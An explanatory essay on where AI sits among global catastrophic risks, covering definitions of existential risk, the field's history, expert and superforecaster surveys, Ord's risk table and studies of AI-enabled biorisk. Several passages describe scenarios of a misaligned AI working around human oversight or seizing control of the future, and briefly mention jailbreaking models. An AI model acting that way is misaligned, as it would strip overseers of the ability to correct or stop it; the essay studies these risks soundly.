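# AI among the global catastrophic risks, and why experts disagree so widely about it

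## Global catastrophic risks and the people who study them

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would do severe harm worldwide. The usual list includes nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since the early 2000s, a small research community has studied these risks together to learn how likely each one is and where money and effort would do the most to prevent them.

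Members of this community disagree widely about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies long-range prediction, gathered 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI, so some gap between their forecasts was certain. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (roughly, one from which humanity never recovers) by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a gap of more than a hundredfold. But a much broader group is also divided. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on human extinction, cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the survey framed the question, gave at least a 10% probability to advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad.

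### Catastrophic and existential

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on the whole range of these dangers, concede that the term "lacks a sharp definition". They use it loosely for risks that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion would count, even if some region escaped unscathed, but one that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, would not. They leave the threshold between these figures vague. By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times, and their very partial list includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

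Forecasting surveys need a more precise threshold, and they often set it much higher, at the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. With about eight billion people alive, that means about 800 million deaths, eighty times the 10 million that Bostrom and Cirkovic had in mind. It is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog essay on one of these surveys. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population by the essay's figures, but both took decades. The 1918 influenza was fast enough but killed only 1% to 5% of humanity.

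Existential risks are a narrower category. The standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that introduced this definition, sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is how many people the event affects (one person, a local group, or everyone), and intensity is whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

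A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could be a global catastrophe without being an existential one. One modelling team cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh estimates that it could kill more than two billion people, though a rival team expects less soot in the atmosphere and a milder outcome. Even two billion deaths would leave most of humanity alive, and Bostrom uses this war as an example of a disaster that would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. Conversely, a repressive world government that never fell might kill few people but would still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could never escape it. If the same regime lasted only ten years, it would count as endurable.

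The word "potential" brings a value judgement into the definition, since people disagree about what humanity ought to become. Bostrom counts even a permanent halt in technological progress as an existential disaster. Critics cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh object that his picture of a desirable future owes a lot to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits, and that most people alive today would probably not share it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and compares several definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value (the worth of each possible future, weighted by its probability). Extinction is a clearer event to ask about. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and other outcomes, so a consistent person must rate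 it at least as probable as extinction.

Three terms recur in discussions of how AI could cause such a disaster. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a person can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. In the scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to extinction, people build a system with superhuman planning ability whose goals do not fully match their own. The system, which need not be hostile to anyone, works around human oversight because oversight stands in the way of its goals, and it might then alter the Earth's environment so much that people do not survive.

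Bostrom and Cirkovic give physical and practical reasons for studying AI in the same field as volcanoes and viruses, though they acknowledge that the grouping may seem odd. Large asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and fine particles into the atmosphere and change the climate, so someone who studies one of them learns about the others. In practical terms, attention is scarce and prevention costs money, and people who look at one danger at a time may focus on whichever has caught the public imagination, or adopt a precaution against one risk that makes another worse.

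### From the bomb-makers to the forecasters

The first scientists to organise around a danger of this kind were veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945, and two years later it printed the first Doomsday Clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In 1957 Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, which kept scientists from both sides of the Cold War talking and did groundwork for several arms treaties. In the early 1980s Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of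 Existential Risk and the People Who Worked to Mitigate It*, think this may be the case in which scientific concern about existential risk most directly influenced policy. They add that the models looked primitive even then, and that Sagan caused even more controversy by going to the press before the scientific paper appeared.

These scientists mostly studied one threat at a time. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which treated all the threats together. Philosophers set its early agenda. After 2009 the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with a given amount of money or work, brought in new people and a lot of funding. Risk analysts and scholars of disasters and the environment also joined, and shifted attention from the hazards to how vulnerable societies are to them. AI researchers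 take part as authors and survey respondents, and forecasters who have done well in prediction contests now work on the same questions.

The field's funding and ideas came largely from the same community. Beard and Torres judged that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists who held that the welfare of future generations is a leading reason to prevent extinction. They also suspected that some people withheld criticism for fear that funding would go elsewhere. If that is right, agreement among ten members of this community is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts, though their shared view may still be correct.

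### Probabilities without a record

Researchers can begin estimating the risk from asteroids with how often they hit the Earth. An object at least a kilometre wide does so about once in half a million years, according to the estimate Bostrom used in 2002, or roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance in an average century. Astronomers have since traced the paths of 95% of the asteroids larger than this, and ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance at 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. The estimate fell because people had learned more about where the asteroids were going.

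Researchers can't start the same way with AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three obstacles to estimating the risk of extinction: some events are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and many scenarios involve several interacting dangers. AGI has no precedent, and AI could also interact with other dangers by speeding up weapons development or worsening a military crisis.

A team cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from natural hazards is below 1 in 870,000. This method cannot be applied to technologies that did not exist during that time. Bostrom argues that even for natural hazards, past survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose that disasters wipe out life on almost every planet like Earth before intelligence evolves. Any beings who ask about their risk must live on one of the exceptions, so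 they would see a long history of survival whether their planet was safe or lucky.

That leaves subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly someone believes something will happen, given what they know. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This later proved physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because the people deciding whether to go ahead could act only on what they knew. Estimates of AI risk also depend on what people know. Two people can give different numbers without either making an arithmetic error, if they know different things or weigh the same evidence differently.

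Bayesian probability, the theory behind much of this work, gives rules for updating such a belief on new evidence. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%, and both then see a test result four times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Each multiplies the odds by four, so the first moves from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4%, and the second from 1:4 to 4:4, or 50%. Both have followed the rules on the same evidence, and the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to 46. Someone who started at 0% would stay there whatever the evidence, which is why, as Beard and Torres explain, the theory does not allow a probability of zero for any outcome, however outlandish.

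The ordinary ways of checking a stated belief work badly here. As Bostrom remarks, only a fool would bet on human extinction, since nobody could collect. Waiting to see what happens doesn't settle much either. President Kennedy is said to have put the probability of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even", while the mathematician John von Neumann, an architect of early American nuclear strategy, reportedly called such a war absolutely certain and expected everyone to die in it. The war did not come, but that is consistent with Kennedy's figure, because an event with a one-in-three chance fails to happen two times out of three. It also doesn't strictly refute von Neumann, since his reported remark gave no date.

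Some scholars doubt that such numbers are worth stating. When the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation about a 50% chance of surviving the century, Beard and Torres judged the figure to be "of little scientific or academic value", though they grant that it drew attention to the subject. Bostrom and Cirkovic think that studying only risks with good statistics would be a worse error, since it would leave out many of the largest ones. A numerical guess is also clearer than a verbal one, because two people who both call an AI catastrophe "unlikely" may believe they agree when one means 0.12% and the other 20%.

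### Two kinds of expert and two kinds of average

If the estimates are judgements, it matters who makes them, and researchers have mostly turned to two groups. Domain experts, such as AI researchers or nuclear policy scholars, work on the risk professionally. They should know the mechanisms, for example which steps of a feared scenario are already feasible and which would need a breakthrough. But that knowledge does not necessarily make them good at estimating probabilities, and people who already fear a danger may be more likely to study it. Superforecasters are generalists who made accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. They are supposed to be well calibrated, which means that about one in ten of the events to which they give a 10% chance occurs. Their record comes mostly from questions that resolved within a year or two, and nobody knows how well their accuracy carries over to forecasts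 about the year 2100.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked domain experts and superforecasters the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, according to the institute's announcement of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The organisers had the participants debate in teams and offered prizes for accuracy, but the two groups' estimates did not converge, according to Astral Codex Ten.

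These results are medians, and the choice of average can change the impression a survey gives. Suppose five people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by five, is 19.2%, higher than four of the five answers. If the most worried person lowers their estimate from 80% to 20%, the mean drops to 7.2% and the median stays at 5%. A journalist could also accurately report that 40% of the respondents see a risk of at least 10%, which is the form of the figure from the survey of AI authors.

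The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, because one extreme answer, or one person who misread the question, can hardly change it. For the same reason, it doesn't show how worried the most worried person is. A planner with no reason to trust any of the five respondents more than the others should use the mean, because it gives their answers equal weight. But the mean barely reflects differences among sceptics. If the second person's answer were 0.001% instead of 1%, a thousandfold change, the mean would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points.

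## How AI joined the list of catastrophic risks, 2000 to 2020

In spring 2000, a widely discussed magazine essay warned that three new technologies, including intelligent machines, might end the human species. In 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published a table of existential risks in which he ranked AI highest, giving it about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. No AI disaster had happened in the meantime. AI rose on these lists because of arguments and informal estimates, and later because the technology improved.

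### One of three dangerous technologies

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). The essay grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) because the products of all three might copy themselves. An engineered microbe or a tiny self-copying machine can become millions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and protected information. Joy thought the new technologies would require little more than knowledge, so a small group or even one person could do enormous damage with them.

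Joy discussed AI as part of robotics. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That might be enough for an intelligent robot, which could then make improved copies of itself. He took one disaster scenario from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to compete with people for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He took another from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose crimes he condemned but whose reasoning he thought had some merit. In Kaczynski's scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Nobody seizes power, but society comes to depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

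Neither route needs a machine with badly chosen goals, which later became the standard worry. Joy's most vivid disaster, "gray goo", didn't involve AI. In it, self-copying molecular machines spread out of control and destroy the living world. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things at the molecular scale, was quite likely within 20 years. For all three technologies he proposed relinquishment, which meant no longer developing the most dangerous kinds, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He admitted that inspectors would struggle to verify this because companies were developing the technologies for profit.

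Joy gave no probability of his own. He quoted the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Both figures cover all dangers combined, so AI's share is unknown. In July, Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his warnings at several forums and on CNN.

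In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, which, according to Beard and Torres, covered AI, biological weapons, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. He gave civilisation a 50% chance of surviving the century, again a single figure for all the risks combined. Two prominent people, Joy and Rees, had now said they feared AI, but neither had said whether he feared it more than an engineered virus.

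### Fourth on Bostrom's list

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted existential risks by how they end. He called the most obvious group "bangs", sudden disasters in which intelligent life from Earth dies out. He listed eleven of them in rough order of probability, mainly as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, then nuclear war, then the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth and a genetically engineered pathogen fifth. Asteroids were tenth and runaway global warming last.

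Bostrom's account of the AI danger was quite different from Joy's. He imagined that the designers of the first superintelligence mistakenly give it the wrong goal. In his example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine needs enough power to carry out its plan, but it doesn't have to copy itself or compete in a market. Bostrom simply assumed that its intellectual advantage might provide that power, and people still disagree about that assumption.

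AI also appears in a second group, which Bostrom called "shrieks", where an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. A superintelligence with faulty goals might take over without killing everyone, or a few people who controlled the first superintelligence might impose their own values on the whole future. Fourth place among the bangs therefore understates AI's importance in the paper. Bostrom didn't give a probability for AI alone, but his subjective opinion was that any figure below 25% for all existential disasters together would be misguided.

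### The 2008 book and survey

Bostrom and Cirkovic published their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* on 3 July 2008. It had 25 authors and gave 13 risks a chapter each. According to Baum's (2009) review in the journal *Risk Analysis*, the editors divided the risks into those from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. They placed AI among the unintended consequences, with climate change and pandemics, and nanotechnology among the hostile acts, with nuclear war.

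Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute for the safety of advanced AI, wrote the AI chapter. He opened a draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. Baum took from the chapter that AI was very hard to assess, and that it might either destroy humanity or, if "Friendly", protect it from all the other risks. No one hopes for such protection from an asteroid or a virus. Baum was glad that the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, which he called "exotic" risks without strong institutional research support, but he regretted that the book had no chapter on methods for collecting expert opinion.

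Two weeks after the book came out, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did collect some opinions, though informally. At a conference on global catastrophic risks held from 17 to 20 July, the organisers handed round a questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians:

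| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
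| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

The separate extinction figures don't add up to 19%, and they don't have to, because nuclear wars are also part of "all wars" and medians from different questions generally don't sum.

AI's rank in 2008 depended heavily on how bad a disaster the question described. It tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, but came seventh out of eight for disasters with at least a million deaths. AI's median was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that many participants thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. For nuclear war, the median fell from 10% to 1%, since most people expected survivors. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the next.

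Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Suppose nine people see the question about AI. Five answer 1%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and the other four leave it blank to mean zero. The median of the five written answers is 5%, but the median of all nine opinions is 1%. The report doesn't give the number of participants or blanks, so readers can't tell how large this effect was.

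They also warned of biases. One is unpacking, the tendency to assign a danger more total probability when its parts are listed separately. Another is the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, and had probably thought and worried about such events more than other scholars had.

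The questionnaire did not include climate change or asteroids, though some participants added them, along with totalitarian world government. The survey therefore can't show that participants feared AI more than climate change. Participants also disagreed about what to do about AI and nanotechnology. Some wanted governments to avoid funding such technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people got them first.

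### What became of the nanotechnology worry

Nanotechnology weapons and AI had the same median estimate in 2008, but in 2020 Ord rated AI as a much greater risk. His table has no separate row for nanotechnology, which he put in a group of "other" human-made risks, together with dystopian governments, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. He gave the whole group about a 1 in 50 chance. Even if nanotechnology accounted for all of that, its probability would be a fifth of his figure for AI. Beard and Torres, whose history of the field runs to 2020, thought it unlikely that anyone could build self-copying nanobots in the next few decades.

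In 2000, Joy thought assemblers were quite likely within 20 years and intelligent robots merely possible by 2030. The assemblers did not come, but AI made visible progress, and by the time Ord was writing his book, programs such as AlphaGo had beaten the best human players at difficult games. This difference in progress is probably the main reason concern about AI separated from concern about assemblers. Nobody had to refute the argument that a self-copying machine could destroy the living world, because such a machine seemed a long way off.

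Part of the worry about nanotechnology may also have moved into the AI scenarios. Bostrom had imagined in 2002 that a superintelligence could quickly perfect designs for nanotechnology. If a superintelligence invented the dangerous machines, a researcher would count the resulting disaster under AI.

A sceptic can fairly use this history against the estimates for AI. In 2008, well-informed people gave a 5% chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons, which later researchers moved to a miscellaneous group, and the AI figure came from the same questionnaire. A defender can reply that the forecasts run to 2100, so nanotechnology weapons may still appear, and that a good forecaster should lower an estimate when progress is slow and raise it when progress is fast. Both points seem right. The 2008 medians depended on guesses about timing, which turned out to be poor for nanotechnology, while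 the pace of AI progress has since given more reason for concern.

### Three waves

Beard and Torres explain the field's changing interests through three "waves" of research. This is one interpretation, and both of them took part in the field. Some of Torres's work belongs to the third wave as they describe it. Many scholars moved between the waves, so Beard and Torres don't claim that these were separate camps or that each one replaced the last.

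The first wave began with Bostrom's paper. Most people in this wave were transhumanists, and many were utilitarians who wanted the future to contain as much well-being as possible. They feared advanced AI but also thought they might need it to reach the future they hoped for. Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies therefore didn't appeal to them, and they looked for ways to develop AI safely. They usually traced a chain of events from a single cause to a catastrophe and looked for a link to break. Bostrom's superintelligence scenario suits this method well because the chain starts with one mistake, giving the AI the wrong goal.

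The second wave grew out of effective altruism. Many of its members gave priority to the control problem, which is how to build a superintelligence whose values match human ones. According to Beard and Torres, they thought extra work on this problem would do more good than extra work on nuclear security or climate change, which already had more resources. They did not necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. The movement also brought money for new research centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and it made numerical guesses a normal part of the field.

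Researchers in the third wave pay more attention to how dangers interact. They have studied the malicious use of AI and its effects on society as well as the arrival of a superintelligence. Some of them doubt that the field chose its subjects well. The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann argues that scholars prefer "sexy" risks, such as AI, which strike suddenly, fit neatly into one discipline and reflect well on human ingenuity. "Unsexy" risks, such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity, build up slowly and cross many disciplines. If Kuhlemann is right, AI got some of its attention because it is interesting to study. That would be a reason to study the neglected risks more, though AI would be no less dangerous.

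### Ord's table

Ord, who helped to start the effective altruism movement, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
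| Other human-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks, such as asteroids and volcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AI's 10% is slightly more than all the other rows combined, which total about 9%. It is also twice the 2008 median, but some of that increase could come simply from Ord's question being wider. The conference participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, while Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, a broader category, over a period about twenty years longer.

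The figures in Ord's table are his own judgement, not the output of a model. He asked readers to treat them as right only to an order of magnitude, since each could easily be three times too high or too low. He had better evidence for some risks than for others. He could base his estimates for natural hazards on how long the human species has survived. He rated nuclear war low partly because he knew of no scientific mechanism by which a war with current arsenals would cause extinction. For AI, he started from the common expert view that machines had roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. If nearly all the danger comes from such machines, his 1 in 10 estimate implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe once they exist.

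The main criticism is that nobody knows enough to be this precise. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, admired the book but was surprised that Ord allowed for an error of only a factor of three. Researchers have data and established models for asteroids, but Aird thought that even the order of magnitude of many other risks might be uncertain after years of study. The 10% estimate for AI could also be a hundred times too high, though it can't be a hundred times too low, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

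Aird also found it unclear what the AI row covers. Ord wrote mainly about a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentioned threats such as people misusing very powerful AI or gradually handing over power to it. He didn't make clear whether the 1 in 10 included these other threats. If the figure leaves them out, his total for AI should be higher.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would be enough to make AI a top priority for society, but they argue that such forecasts are far too unreliable to be used this way. Past data can't settle the question in either direction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains that a trend based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably yield a very low chance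 of extinction, but it would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

Ranking risks creates a further problem, because the top entry on a list of very uncertain estimates is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and an assessor's guesses are, at random, either ten times too high or ten times too low. At least one guess will almost certainly be 1 in 100 and top the list. The estimates for AI are among the most uncertain, though we can't tell from this how far off Ord's figure is. Agreement between independent assessors would make a large error less likely, but Ord worked at the same Oxford institute that ran the 2008 survey. Aird noted that similar estimates might mean that both were about right, or that one had influenced the other.

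Ord returned to the figures in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024. He thought the risk from climate change had gone down, because the world was no longer heading for the highest emissions and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how much warming emissions would cause. He thought nuclear risk had gone up after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia due to expire and funding for arms-control work collapsing. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction.

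On AI, he was encouraged that the leading systems were now language models, which were trained on an enormous amount of text about human values and were not inherently agents that pursue goals. The scenario in his book therefore no longer applied directly. He expected that people could turn these models into powerful agents, as companies have since done. He also welcomed governments' new interest in AI, but worried that competition between the largest technology companies would lead them to take more risks. He said none of his estimates had moved very far, and he gave no new ones. He had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten, so even if the risk from AI had doubled since 2020, the table could still show 1 in 10.

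## AI as a hazard of its own, an aggravator of other risks and a slow process

Suppose a person with little training in biology uses a chatbot's help to make a dangerous virus and starts a pandemic. It isn't obvious whether this disaster belongs in the row of Ord's table for engineered pandemics or the one for unaligned AI. The chatbot did what its user wanted, so "unaligned" fits badly, but without the chatbot there would have been no pandemic. Others might blame the company that sold the person synthetic DNA without checking the order. These views reflect different ways of placing AI among the catastrophic risks, and the choice affects how large the risk from AI appears to be.

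### Sorting by cause

Most lists of catastrophic risks, including Ord's, sort disasters by what sets them off. They list AI separately because it could cause a catastrophe without a virus or a bomb. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this "decisive" risk. In its scenario, a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal starts a disruption that spreads fast because factories, power grids and financial markets are so closely connected. Nothing then slows the disruption, since each gain in computing power makes the machine better at gaining more.

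Sorting dangers by cause gives each a single number, which makes them easy to compare, but the boundaries between them are partly a matter of convenience. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explained that he doesn't class even naturally arising pandemics as a natural risk, because people may make new outbreaks more likely and travel enough to spread them further than in the past. Humanity's survival for some 2,000 centuries is therefore weaker evidence about pandemics than about asteroids, and Ord counts as natural only the risks for which that evidence is good.

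The boundaries of the AI row are equally flexible. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* lists several dozen AI catastrophes and sorts them by how powerful the AI is and who is acting, which might be a careless programmer, a terrorist, a company owner who puts profit before safety, or the AI itself. It counts a terrorist using present-day AI to make a pathogen as an AI risk. It also includes disasters that happen because there was no AI to prevent them. By that standard, an asteroid impact could go on the list if a sufficiently advanced AI would have deflected the asteroid.

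### AI as a risk factor

A risk factor makes other catastrophes more likely or worse without being a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is a common example, because it raises the chance that someone will use nuclear or biological weapons. AI could also be a risk factor, and it could reduce some risks too. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) gives surveillance as an example of both. AI that can sift huge amounts of data might catch someone who is engineering a pandemic, but it might also find a country's hidden nuclear weapons. That would undermine deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack.

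Turchin and Denkenberger describe a cyberattack by a computer virus with some AI built in. The virus could adapt itself to many kinds of hardware and write convincing emails to trick people into installing it. If it reached nuclear control systems, it could cause a global catastrophe by infecting only a few of them.

With pandemics, the main worry is that AI will give more people the ability to make a pathogen. Ord points out that the historical record covers only the rather small number of people who could have done something so terrible. If a hundred times as many people gain that ability, the record is of very little use for predicting what will happen next.

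The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to put numbers on this. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Then they asked how the answer would change if large language models (the technology behind chatbots) reached various levels of ability, and if governments and companies adopted safeguards. These were the median expert's answers:

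| Assumption | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies protect their models against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into giving help it should refuse), and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.3% is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already includes whatever help from AI the experts expected by then.

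The experts underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk was already 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, the median was again 0.3%, on a slightly broader question that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Either these respondents hadn't taken the test result into account, or they thought it mattered less than the first group had said it would.

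One reason to give the test less weight is that answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial by the non-profit Active Site that measured practical skill directly. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the language models of mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% (about five people) and 5.2% (about four).

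With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, and the models it tested are now old. After seeing the result, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the median risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives another estimate, based on historical cases and expert judgement. If AI enables many more science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack, the estimated yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

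These estimates are more useful for showing how much AI might raise a risk that people already count under another name. None of them can go straight into a table of existential risks, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would have to be 8,000 times deadlier to reach the usual survey threshold for a global catastrophe.

### Catastrophes without a single trigger

In both approaches, the analyst looks for an event that starts the disaster. Liu and colleagues think researchers focus too much on such events. They express risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. In an earthquake, the quake is the hazard, weak buildings are the vulnerability, and their location in an earthquake zone is the exposure. A large enough hazard can destroy humanity by itself, but a fragile society could also collapse after a small shock. Civilisations have often declined slowly, through several weaknesses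 at once, and Liu and colleagues call the modern equivalent a "boring apocalypse".

In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) also look beyond the trigger and ask which vital system breaks down, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people failed to prevent it. Pandemics that look the same to a doctor can differ on the last question. One might begin because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because a virus escaped from a laboratory. The escape might involve a careless technician, an employer who hired too few staff, and national or international authorities who didn't enforce the rules.

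Under this scheme, AI is only part of the explanation for the pandemic that was started with a chatbot's help. The virus attacks the human body and spreads through the air and on planes, as a natural virus could. Several institutions that could have stopped the attack failed to, including an AI company with weak safeguards, a DNA seller that didn't screen the order, and a government that didn't require screening.

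Kasirzadeh applies this kind of thinking to AI as a whole. In what she calls "accumulative" risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed public trust, and small laboratories are using AI to make deadlier pathogens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A list of disasters sorted by trigger would classify this collapse as a cyberattack, although a healthier society might have recovered from the attack.

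In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could gradually lose influence without any final shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American economic output for over a century, and household spending accounts for about 70% of it, so companies depend on people both as workers and as customers. Governments depend on people for taxes. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human workers lose out to those that don't, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favour of more automation.

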